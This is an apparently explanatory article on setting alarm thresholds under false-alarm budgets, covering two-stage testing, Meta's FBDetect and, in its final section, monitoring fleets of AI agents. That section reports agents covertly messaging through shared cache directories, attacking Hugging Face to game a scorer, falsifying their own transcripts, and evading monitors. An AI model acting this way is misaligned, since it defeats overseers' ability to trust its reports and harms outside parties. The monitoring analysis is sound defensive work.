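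7. **Replay past incidents and quiet weeks.** The replay shows which level would have caught each incident first and whether the false alarms stay within the budget. If a level never catches anything before the others do, the company can remove it and give its share to the rest.

8. **Test inside a service only after its average has raised an alarm.** Selecting services every minute with Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would bring back the 144 false lists a day, while the thresholds in step 6 keep pages within the weekly budget. When one service average out of 100 crosses its threshold, the system can test that service's metrics at 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.1%, and attach the results to the page.

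## Filter candidate alarms in stages before paging anyone

The company can also use a second test to decide whether to page an engineer. The system first applies a loose threshold, called a screen, to every reading. Each reading that crosses it becomes a candidate alarm, which the system tests again on new data.

Screening 14.4 million checks a day at a p-value of 10⁻⁴ leaves 1,440 false candidates. If the system then tests each candidate's next reading at the same p-value, and the two readings are independent, about 0.14 candidates a day survive by chance, or one a week. That is the company's whole budget for false alarms, and neither test needs a threshold above 3.9 standard deviations.

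*Two-Stage Testing in a high dimensional setting* (2024) gives the general rule that the company has to correct only for the second-stage tests if the two stages are independent when nothing is wrong. The screen passes 10,080 false candidates a week, so a Bonferroni correction that allows one false page a week sets the second-stage significance level at 1/10,080, again about 10⁻⁴.

Every row of the table allows one false page a week. A looser screen misses fewer faults but passes more candidates, so the second test has to be stricter to stay within that limit.

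| Screen | False candidates a day | Second test | Chance of catching a four-deviation fault, second test on one new reading | Same, second test on the average of five new readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 144,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 92% |
| 10⁻³ | 14,400 | 10⁻⁵ | 26% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,440 | 10⁻⁴ | 30% | 54% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 144 | 10⁻³ | 26% | 34% |

A single check at 5.73 standard deviations catches 4% of these faults. With a screen at 10⁻⁴ and an average of five new readings, the company detects a four-deviation fault after about seven minutes, compared with 24 minutes at the fixed threshold. A CUSUM chart takes five or six minutes without a second stage. A screen is therefore most useful when the second test, such as a simulated customer login or a detailed server profile, uses too many resources to run on every metric.

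Two moderate thresholds are also easier to verify than one extreme one, because a week of readings from one metric is enough for a conformal p-value of 10⁻⁴. The company should use a different week for each stage. If both stages share one calibration set, an unlucky set makes both thresholds too low, which raises the fleet's average from one false page a week to two.

### Test the candidates on new data

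If the second test uses only the reading that triggered the screen, every candidate passes and the company gets 1,440 false pages a day. Mixing that reading with new data is a less obvious mistake, but it still causes many false pages. Suppose the system averages five readings, including the one that triggered the screen. That reading is already at least 3.9 standard deviations from normal, so about 1.1% of the false candidates pass the second test instead of 0.01%, and the company gets about 16 false pages a day.

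*Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to make the screen independent of the second test, for example by splitting the data. The other is to adjust the second test for the selection, which reduces its power. To split the data without waiting for new readings, the company could screen on half of a service's servers and test on the other half. This fails if a burst of traffic reaches both halves.

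*Two-Stage Testing in a high dimensional setting* also warns that independence between pairs of tests isn't enough to limit the probability of a false alarm. This matters if the company bases the second threshold on the number of candidates, because that number depends on every metric. If the company fixes the second threshold in advance, the expected number of false pages stays within the budget as long as each metric's second test is independent of its own screen.

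### Several breaches in a row

Many monitoring systems test in stages, raising an alarm only after several successive readings cross the threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, three independent breaches in a row have a probability of 0.0027³, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The company's fleet would raise about 0.3 false alarms a day, compared with 38,900 if one breach were enough.

The rule can't raise an alarm before the third reading, so it adds at least two minutes to every detection. The added delay is much longer for small faults, because the count restarts whenever a reading falls below the threshold. The last column shows a single threshold with the same false-alarm rate as the rule.

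| Size of fault in standard deviations | Average wait for one breach of 3 | Average wait for three in a row | Average wait for one breach of 5.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 checks | 60 days | about a year |
| 3 | 2 checks | 14 checks | 220 checks |
| 4 | 1.2 checks | 4.3 checks | 19 checks |
| 6 | 1 check | 3 checks | 1.5 checks |

The rule works well for moderate faults that persist. It never detects a fault that lasts only two minutes, however large. A CUSUM chart needs only 37 checks to detect a one-deviation shift.

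The rate of 0.3 false alarms a day also requires independent readings. If successive readings of a metric have a correlation of 0.5, the fleet has about 160 false triple breaches a day. If the correlation is 0.9 and fades steadily with time, it has about 9,300, in roughly 4,000 separate episodes. At that correlation, the second and third readings add little evidence. The company can space the three readings further apart, but this delays alarms further.

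### How Meta measures small regressions

Meta, which runs its services on millions of its own servers, uses a much longer series of filters in a system called FBDetect. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system watches about 800,000 time series for regressions, which are lasting changes for the worse, such as higher processor (CPU) use after a code change. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) extends the description and adds counts for each filter. *A real-time framework for detecting efficiency regressions in a globally distributed codebase* (2018), which covers an earlier system at Meta, warned of thousands of false positives overrunning the repair queue.

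FBDetect looks for regressions as small as 0.005% of a service's CPU use. Such a small change can't be seen in the noise of the whole service, so FBDetect measures individual subroutines, the named blocks of code that make up a program. If a subroutine uses 0.1% of the service's CPU and causes the whole regression, its own use rises by 0.005/0.1, or 5%.

This helps only because a subroutine's measurements are also less noisy. The smallest detectable change is proportional to √(σ²/*n*), where σ² is the variance of the measurements and *n* is their number. If a program consists of *k* similar subroutines that fluctuate independently, each has 1/*k* of the variance, and FBDetect can find a change √*k* times smaller. On FrontFaaS, a Meta platform that runs on more than half a million servers, the median subroutine above a minimum size uses 0.0083% of the CPU. Yoon and colleagues therefore estimate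 *k* at about 12,000, which would make the detectable change about 110 times smaller. Real subroutines don't fluctuate independently, so this figure is only a rough guide.

A service average is better when a fault affects many metrics weakly, but a code change often affects one subroutine strongly. FBDetect measures each subroutine by regularly sampling which subroutines are running on each server. If a subroutine appears in 8 of 100 samples, FBDetect estimates its CPU use at 8%.

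The finer measurements turn one series per service into thousands. FBDetect first searches each series for a change point, a moment when the average seems to shift, and tests it at a significance level of 1%. With 800,000 healthy series and accurate p-values, one scan would produce about 8,000 false candidates. The true number is probably higher, because FBDetect uses the same readings to pick the most likely change point in a series and to test it.

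### FBDetect's filters

Over one month, FBDetect found 3.96 million sudden change points on FrontFaaS. Wang and colleagues give the number left after each filter.

| Filter | Candidates left | Share removed by this filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,960,000 | |
| Persistence | 10,850 | 99.7% |
| Seasonality | 8,460 | 22% |
| Minimum size | 5,150 | 39% |
| Merging repeats from overlapping time windows | 4,600 | 11% |
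| Fast merging of similar regressions | 1,120 | 76% |
| Cost shifts | 650 | 42% |
| Slower merging across types of metric | 210 | 68% |

The fast filters come first, so that the slow ones have fewer candidates to examine.

**Persistence.** Server failures, maintenance and bursts of traffic can change a metric for seconds to hours. Yoon and colleagues report that typical change-point detection would have a 99.7% false-positive rate at Meta, meaning that nearly all the detected changes were temporary, not that 99.7% of normal checks raised an alarm.

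To find small regressions on FrontFaaS, FBDetect compares a four-hour window with the ten days before it, then uses the next six hours of data to check whether the change lasts. This check delays alerts by six hours. A second configuration scans for regressions of 3% or more without the extra window.

Meta's engineers needed three attempts to define when a regression "lasts". The first version checked whether the metric later moved in the opposite direction, but a brief dip after a real regression made it discard the regression. The second version checked whether the metric was falling back towards its past level. It failed when the past readings included an old spike, because the new regression then looked normal by comparison.

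The current version divides the range of values into 20 bands and ignores any band with less than 3% of the readings, so a short spike no longer counts as normal. It keeps a candidate if most of the new readings fall in bands that were rare before, unless those readings are unusually low. It keeps any other candidate only if the change is large compared with past readings, shows a lasting upward trend, and is still present at the end.

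This filter uses some new readings, but it also reuses readings that helped trigger the candidate. Meta therefore can't calculate the filter's false-alarm rate by multiplying two probabilities, as the company could for its two-stage test, and has to measure it from results.

**Seasonality.** A daily peak can look like a regression. If a series has a repeating pattern, FBDetect subtracts the pattern, compares the medians before and after the change point, and discards the candidate if the difference is small relative to the remaining noise. It removes the pattern before looking for gradual regressions but after detecting sudden ones, because the smoothing could hide a sudden change.

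A **cost shift** occurs when a developer moves code from one subroutine to another. The second then uses more CPU and the first uses less, but the total stays the same. FBDetect compares the subroutine with a related group, such as its callers or the subroutines in the same part of the program, and discards the candidate alarm if the group's total has hardly changed. The group must be small, because normal fluctuations in a group that uses 20% of the CPU would hide a regression of 0.005%.

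Yoon and colleagues found that 34% of subroutine-level regressions were cost shifts. This figure combines three workloads, one of which doesn't use the filter. Without that workload, the share is 44%, based on Wang and colleagues' counts. These false alarms result directly from measuring subroutines, since moving code within a service doesn't change the service's total.

**Merging duplicates.** A subroutine's measured CPU use includes the subroutines it calls, so one slow subroutine also raises the measured use of every subroutine that calls it. FBDetect first groups regressions that have similar shapes, names and possible causes, and keeps one from each group. A slower step then compares the remaining regressions in pairs and can merge, for example, a rise in CPU use with a fall in requests served. Merging saves developers work, but it doesn't make the remaining reports more likely to be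 true.

### How many of the reports are real

In a one-month evaluation, FBDetect reported 217 regressions on FrontFaaS. Developers confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false, a precision of 70% among those 70 reports. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether they were real, and did nothing about the other 24. Depending on how many of these 147 were real, precision across all the reports could be anywhere from 23% to 90%. Yoon and colleagues found signs that many of the 123 resolved cases were real, including 24 whose cause developers had confirmed. Of the 21 confirmed false alarms, 15 were cost shifts that the filter had missed.

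The reports are tickets spread across tens of thousands of developers. Each developer gets one about every four years, so a precision of 70% is tolerable. It would be much harder to accept if one engineer were paged for all 217 reports.

False alarms can still make developers ignore real ones. Wang and colleagues studied 486 code changes that had triggered warnings from both FBDetect and ServiceLab, Meta's system for testing changes before release. In 482 cases, developers had ignored ServiceLab's warning and released the change. They were right to do so in 220 cases and wrong in the other 262.

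Meta also fills in missing labels with AutoLabeler, a program that uses language models to classify each report from developers' comments. It reduced a backlog of 1,278 unclassified reports to 379. On reports that people had already labelled, it was right 97% of the time when it chose "cost shift", but it found only 63% of the cost shifts.

In a 2026 account, Meta says FBDetect catches thousands of regressions a week. After FBDetect identifies the change responsible, an AI agent writes a proposed repair and sends it to the developer who made the change. Meta says automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. If false alarms also take less time to dismiss, a team can tolerate more of them. However, Meta doesn't say how many of the reported regressions are false alarms or how long developers spend reviewing unnecessary repairs.

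Meta's performance testing for machine-learning training is a clearer example of a loose screen followed by a strict test on new data. Repeating every test many times would take too many scarce processors, so ServiceLab runs benchmarks continuously and FBDetect looks for regressions in the results. When FBDetect finds one, ServiceLab runs new, repeated tests on the suspected changes, halving the list each time. In one case, it found the cause among 11,769 suspected changes with 25 tests in four and a half hours.

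### What the filters may discard

Every filter can also remove real faults, and these losses compound. If each of five filters keeps 95% of the real faults that reach it, only 77% survive all five. The persistence filter may discard a fault that comes and goes, and the seasonality filter may discard one that occurs at the same time each day. If a developer makes one subroutine slower and another in the same group faster, the cost-shift filter may mistake the two changes for moved code. Merging alarms can hide a second fault that began at the same time as the first.

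To check for misses, Yoon and colleagues looked at the four performance incidents recorded on FrontFaaS in 2023. FBDetect had detected two, but developers did not act in time. In the third, a developer had not sent the relevant metric to FBDetect, and the fourth did not come from a change to the code or configuration. A search of three years of incidents across Meta found one that FBDetect should have caught. The cost-shift filter had discarded a regression that caused errors in 0.015% of a large service's requests.

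This is good evidence that FBDetect rarely misses a large fault, but it is weak evidence about the smallest regressions, because a missed increase of 0.005% is unlikely to cause an incident or attract anyone's attention.

The same gap weakens a comparison with EGADS, Yahoo's anomaly-detection software, because Yoon and colleagues assumed that FBDetect had missed no regressions. The test used 107 series in which FBDetect had reported a regression, 76 of them correctly, and about 35,000 in which it had reported none. FBDetect's false-positive rate was only 0.09%, although 29% of its reports were false. The only EGADS algorithm with a false-positive rate below 2% missed 84% of the real regressions, but FBDetect had already found all the regressions known to be in the test.

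Artificial faults can help measure how many real faults the filters discard. Meta creates artificial regressions for ServiceLab by inserting useless instructions into a program or altering the recorded measurements. Adding one instruction for every hundred simulates a regression of about 1%. The company could similarly add faults of known size and duration to stored readings and count how many pass each filter. If 100 varied faults all pass every filter, it can be 95% confident that the filters discard fewer than about 3% of faults like those.

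## Monitor large populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, running commands and using other software. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Companies watch such agents with a monitor, often another language model, which reads what an agent has done and scores how suspicious it looks. The monitor makes many checks, real misbehaviour is rare, and only a few people are available to review the alarms.

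### False alarms and hours of review

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and its monitor scores each agent's work once an hour, for a total of 720,000 scores a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 720 false alarms a day, which would take 60 hours to review at five minutes each.

If one session in 100,000 is bad, the fleet has about seven bad sessions a day. A monitor that catches 90% of them adds 6.5 real alarms to the 720 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. Reviewers would read about 112 sessions for every bad one they found.

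If the company can handle only 20 false alarms a day, the false-positive rate must be no more than about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 36,000. By the 3/*n* rule, about 108,000 clean sessions without an alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. The fleet produces that many sessions in less than four hours, and people only have to read those that raise an alarm. The sample should still cover several days and many kinds of task, because agents on similar tasks tend to trigger false alarms together.

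The bad sessions that the monitor misses are much harder to count, because they are hidden among hundreds of thousands of normal ones. If reviewers read 20 randomly chosen sessions a day, they would find a bad one about once every 14 years. The company therefore has to estimate the catch rate from bad sessions it creates and plants itself.

Anthropic filters its alarms in stages. Raj reports that one monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August this monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 690 a day. A second system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) adds that the flagged transcripts go through further automated review, and only about 50 a week reach a person.

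Seven cases a day is a manageable workload, but neither article gives the share of blocks that were mistakes or the share of bad sessions that the automated review discards. Because the bad sessions missed at each stage add up, the company should insert planted test sessions at the first stage and count one as caught only if it reaches a person.

### What OpenAI's alert counts can show

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, and many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. None reached the highest level, reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently works towards a hidden aim.

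A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, that is one alert per 30,000 sessions, close to the rate the company with 30,000 agents needs. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that a monitor can read a large amount of real agent work without overwhelming its reviewers. The report doesn't separate false alarms from real misbehaviour, so we can't calculate the monitor's precision.

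The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret because the monitor may miss sessions that should trigger one. If it catches a share *s* of these sessions, and *n* sessions pass without a top-level alert, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of such sessions is below about 3/(*ns*). The table uses *n* = 30 million.

| Share of the most serious sessions the monitor catches | Highest rate consistent with no alerts | Sessions at that rate |
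|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 9 million | 3 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |

OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is reassuring, but the report doesn't say how many interactions employees reported. If there were 20, the monitor could still miss about 14% of similar cases. Employees are also most likely to report obvious misbehaviour, which should be the easiest kind for a monitor to catch.

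### Coarse scores and tight budgets

Monitors for agents can have the same problem as Srivastava and Paul's fraud detectors, which gave many clean sessions the same top score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use a scale from 1 to 10 and average several scores from the same monitor. Without averaging, the strictest threshold flags every session that scores 10. If 0.5% of clean sessions score 10, the company gets 3,600 false alarms a day and can get fewer only by raising no alarms at all.

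An average of five scores can take 46 values instead of 10, but this helps only if the five scores differ. A monitor that misunderstands a harmless session may give it a 10 every time. If this happens in one clean session in 1,000, 720 false alarms a day still get the top score. The company could review a random 20 of the sessions with the top score, but it would find fewer than 3% of the bad sessions in that group. A second test on new evidence, as in two-stage testing, is a better way to break the ties.

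Pramod and colleagues tested 17 versions of their monitors on about 6,200 conversations between users, agents and tools. The conversations contained two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent on their own. In a prompt injection, harmful instructions reach the agent through a tool, for example in an email that the agent reads.

Pramod and colleagues measured performance partly by the AUC, also called AUROC, which is the probability that a random bad session scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on injections. They also measured the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate below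 10%. In a fleet with 720,000 sessions a day, a rate of 10% would mean 72,000 false alarms and 6,000 hours of review.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss every bad session when the allowed false-positive rate is low. Suppose every bad session scores higher than 92% of clean sessions but lower than the other 8%. The AUC is 0.92, but any threshold with a false-positive rate below 8% catches no bad sessions.

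Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar failure with activation monitors, which read the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. One test used agents that had received injected instructions. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an agent carried out the instructions. Gao treats this evidence as insufficient because he had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance. Even so, if the cases are independent, detecting none of 38 makes a detection rate above 8% unlikely.

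In the same test, two monitors with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Results were better in two other tests by Gao, where the monitors combined activations with the visible text. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different monitor, which predicts from an agent's steps so far whether its task will fail. The table shows the results.

| What the monitor looks for | AUROC | Share caught, threshold set for 5% false alarms | Share caught, threshold set for 10% |
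|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests (Gao) | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals before they happen (Gao) | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Injected instructions carried out (Gao) | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | not given |
| Tasks that will fail (Huang and colleagues) | not given | not given | 56% to 93%, depending on the benchmark |

Although AUROC was higher for high-stakes requests than for refusals, the monitor caught a smaller share of them at both thresholds.

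A 10% limit on the false-positive rate is more reasonable for failed tasks than for serious misbehaviour, because failures are much more common. If 30% of tasks fail and a monitor at that limit catches three-quarters of the failures, 76% of its alarms are correct. If one session in 100,000 involves serious misbehaviour, a monitor with the same false-positive rate is correct in about 0.01% of its alarms, even if it catches every bad session.

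Huang and colleagues set their thresholds from successful runs, using a form of the conformal method that a company can also use for server metrics. However, when they checked 265 successful runs on customer-service tasks against explicit rules, they found violations in 21. A company looking for misbehaviour would have to remove such runs from its calibration data.

Gao's method for choosing a threshold makes a stronger promise. With confidence 1 − δ, the false-positive rate for new cases of the same kind is at most α. To set any threshold at all, it needs at least

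*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

independent clean cases. For α = 5% and δ = 5%, *m* is 59. For α = 10%, it is 29. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent clean cases, so the method refused to set a threshold. Without one, the monitor would have raised no false alarms, but he warns against counting that as a success. For 20 false alarms a day among 720,000 sessions, the formula gives about 108,000, the same as the 3/*n* rule.

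### One session can contain many checks

The company has to decide what counts as one case before it measures false alarms. Gao points out that a false-positive rate of 5% on each check becomes 40% over a clean task with ten checks, if the checks are independent. He recommends measuring the rate on whole tasks or sessions, because that is what a person reviews.

If an agent makes 45 decisions an hour and the monitor checks each one, an hourly false-alarm limit of 1 in 36,000 allows a false-positive rate of only about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per decision. This is the Bonferroni limit, so it holds even if the checks are correlated. The company can also score each session by its highest check score and calibrate the threshold on the highest scores from past clean sessions, which accounts for correlation between checks in the same session.

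Checking only at the end of each session would be simpler, but it could be too late to stop damage. Pramod and colleagues define a window that starts when an agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending an email that asks for passwords at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm before message 25 would interrupt the agent without good reason, and one after message 68 would be too late. The median window is ten messages for decomposition attacks and only two for injections. All their monitors, including those with a high AUC, were poor at raising the first alarm inside the window for decomposition attacks.

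A CUSUM chart that needs 37 checks to detect a small shift would also miss most of these windows. It is better suited to behaviour that builds up over several pieces of work. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task across several changes to a program. Giving the monitor a longer history wasn't enough to catch it, but a monitor that tracked growing suspicion did. CUSUM is based on the same idea, but the study doesn't show that a CUSUM threshold would keep false alarms within a given budget.

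### How agents differ from servers

A server metric can produce 10,000 readings in a week, enough to learn what is normal for it, but an agent that exists for one hour produces only one session score. Even methods for fleets with changing membership assume several readings from each stream.

The company can instead compare each agent with others doing similar work. If it divides its sessions equally among 100 kinds of task, each kind has 7,200 sessions a day. A conformal p-value of 1 in 36,000 then requires five days of clean sessions. A single threshold for all tasks needs less data, but its false alarms may come mostly from one kind of task, such as security testing, which can look suspicious even when the agent does what its users asked.

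Most of the agents may also run on the same model, so an update can change all their scores at once. Suppose the scores of clean sessions follow a normal distribution, and a threshold 4.03 standard deviations above their average gives 20 false alarms a day. The scores of bad sessions have the same spread, and the monitor catches 90% of those sessions. The table shows the effect of an update that moves every score by the same amount.

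| Shift in all scores, in standard deviations | False alarms a day | Share of bad sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 880 | 99% |
| +0.5 | 150 | 96% |
| 0 | 20 | 90% |
| −0.5 | 2 | 78% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 61% |

Reviewers will notice an increase in false alarms within hours. They may welcome a decrease in false alarms, even though the monitor now misses more than twice as many bad sessions. The company can detect both changes by watching the average score, as it would for a fleet of servers. A shift of half a standard deviation is easy to see in the average, even if the scores are slightly correlated.

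Setting a new threshold from the updated model's sessions restores the false-alarm rate, but it can hide a new fault. If the updated model deletes files without permission in 2% of its sessions, those sessions enter the calibration data and the threshold moves above them. Before recalibrating, people should read some of the new model's highest-scoring sessions. The company also needs to repeat its planted tests, because the monitor may detect the old model's misbehaviour better than the new model's.

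A change in the agents' instructions can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If 1% of sessions use a new set of instructions and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of those, it raises 360 extra false alarms a day. The company should group alarms from sessions with the same instructions, so that a reviewer can dismiss them together.

Unlike disks or processors, agents may also change their behaviour in response to monitoring. A method calibrated on clean sessions can still limit false alarms, because its guarantee concerns only clean sessions. But its catch rate can fall, because an agent that learns what triggers the monitor can avoid triggering it. Planted tests that don't imitate this avoidance will overestimate the catch rate.

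### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that tried to alter the evidence a monitor would read. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

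On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a series of tests with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of one another's activity. One agent began leaving messages by creating directories in the repository's cache. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

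Many of the agents were looking for a way to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified parts of them. In those parts, the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people, and the falsified parts that METR found were small tests. But any monitor that relied only on the transcripts would still have received false information. A company can compare transcripts with network and system logs that the agents can't edit.

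The attack also shows that agents can be far from independent. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each of the 700 participants, it would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. But the agents shared methods, so a monitor that failed to understand one method might have missed hundreds of agents. METR's AI classifier found falsified commands in 96 transcripts but missed some others, including those of the agent that had started the message board. METR's investigation didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it can't show which monitor would have stopped the attack.

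The investigation also suggests that five minutes per session is optimistic for a complicated case. METR spent about $400,000 on access to AI models over six days, mostly to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and the message board. That is roughly $300 per transcript.

### Pairs, groups and shared resources

A company could look for secret cooperation by comparing the agents in pairs. The number of pairs among *N* agents is

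*N*(*N* − 1)/2

so 30,000 agents form about 450 million pairs. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the number of pairs.

If the company checks every pair of agents once an hour, it makes 10.8 billion checks a day. To stay within a budget of 20 false alarms a day, the threshold must be 5.9 standard deviations, compared with 4.0 for individual sessions. Computing power is likely to be a bigger problem than the higher threshold, especially if each check requires a language model to read two long transcripts. Checking pairs may also miss a plan that is divided among many agents so that no two of them look suspicious together. Checking larger groups would require far more computing power, since 30,000 agents form 4.5 trillion groups of three.

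Testing a whole group avoids having to list every combination. Suppose 700 agents have scores one standard deviation above normal, which is too little for most to trigger an alarm individually. The table shows the signal in the average score of two possible groups, calculated with the same formula as for server metrics.

| Group | Signal if scores are independent | Signal if every pair has a correlation of 0.01 |
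|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 agents | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,200 agents that include the 700 | 20 | 5.6 |

The average over all agents is useful only if their scores are almost independent, which is unlikely when they run on the same model. The smaller group gives a strong signal either way, but the company has to know which agents to put in it. Grouping by test wouldn't have isolated the 1,200 agents on the message board, because OpenAI's tests involved tens of thousands of agents.

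The company could also group agents by the resources they share. It could record which agents use each directory, account or outside website, and look for resources with an unusual number of users. If each of 30,000 agents uses 100 resources, there are three million records to examine, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of agents. On the message board, the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, nearly all in one part of the repository's cache. Counting new directories there might have revealed the activity without any need to judge individual transcripts. Many legitimate resources are popular too, so the company would have to compare each count with its normal level.

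### Summaries of many sessions

Averages and counts can show that a group of agents is behaving unusually, but a reviewer also needs to know what the agents are doing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic introduced for monitoring agents that operate a computer for its customers. A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites particular interactions, which a person can read to check the conclusion.

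Sumers and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks a button on a website. A single click could be an ordinary test of the site, but thousands could be a click farm, which cheats advertisers by imitating interested visitors. A monitor can't detect this pattern by scoring each click separately, but it can by summarizing the user's activity. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't mention them.

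If each report covers 300 sessions, 720,000 sessions a day produce 2,400 reports. Summarizing those reports 300 at a time would reduce them to eight, which one person could read in a morning. Sumers and colleagues describe only two levels of summaries, so the third is a proposal, and each level could omit a crucial detail.

Reviewers at Anthropic judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. At 720,000 summaries a day, that leaves 14,400 incomplete ones. Bad sessions may be more likely than others to get an incomplete summary, particularly if the agent tries to hide what it did. Sumers and colleagues say the reports on whole users were highly reliable, but they give no false-positive rate for those reports and call the method early research.

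The method can find cooperation between agents only if their summaries appear in the same report. If the company sorted its 30,000 current agents randomly into 100 reports, each report would cover 300 agents, including about 12 of the 1,200 on a message board. A group of ten would mostly end up in separate reports. If the company instead grouped agents by the directories they had used, four reports could consist entirely of agents from the board. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its current monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but gives no results for this.

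### Methods tried on agents and methods only proposed

The next table lists several methods as proposals. They have worked on servers, medical records or simulated streams, but these studies of agents did not test them.

| Method | Status for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from past clean runs | Tested by Huang and colleagues and by Gao | The tests used false-alarm limits of 5% or 10%, while 20 reviews a day require 0.003% |
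| One limit for several detectors together | Tested by Srivastava and Paul on simulated payments | Too many clean sessions share the highest score |
| Filtering in stages | In use at Anthropic | Each stage may discard bad sessions |
| Hierarchical summarization | In use at Anthropic | The grouping determines which cooperation is visible |
| Evidence accumulated over several pieces of work | Tested by Hills and colleagues, but CUSUM thresholds are a proposal | Many agents stop before enough evidence accumulates |
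| Benjamini-Hochberg on each day's sessions | Proposal | It needs very small p-values and a lot of clean data |
| E-detectors | Proposal | They need several readings from the same agent, user or project |
| Group averages, mixtures and higher criticism | Proposal | A shared model makes scores move together |
| Counts of agents that use the same resource | Proposal | Many shared resources are legitimate |

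The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could work well for producing a daily list of sessions for reviewers. With the normally distributed scores from the earlier example and a false discovery rate of 10%, it would find about five of the day's seven bad sessions and add less than one false alarm on average. A fixed threshold that allows 20 false alarms a day would find between six and seven. With conformal p-values, however, the procedure needs about 7.2 million clean sessions for comparison before it can flag a single session, or about a million to flag seven together. The fleet produces 7.2 million sessions in ten days, but a model update during that time could make the older ones unusable.

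A company can test the proposed methods for monitoring groups of agents by having some agents cooperate in a harmless way. For example, it could instruct 10, 50 or 200 agents to exchange meaningless messages through a shared directory and record which method detects this first. It should also run each method on days without planted messages to count false alarms.
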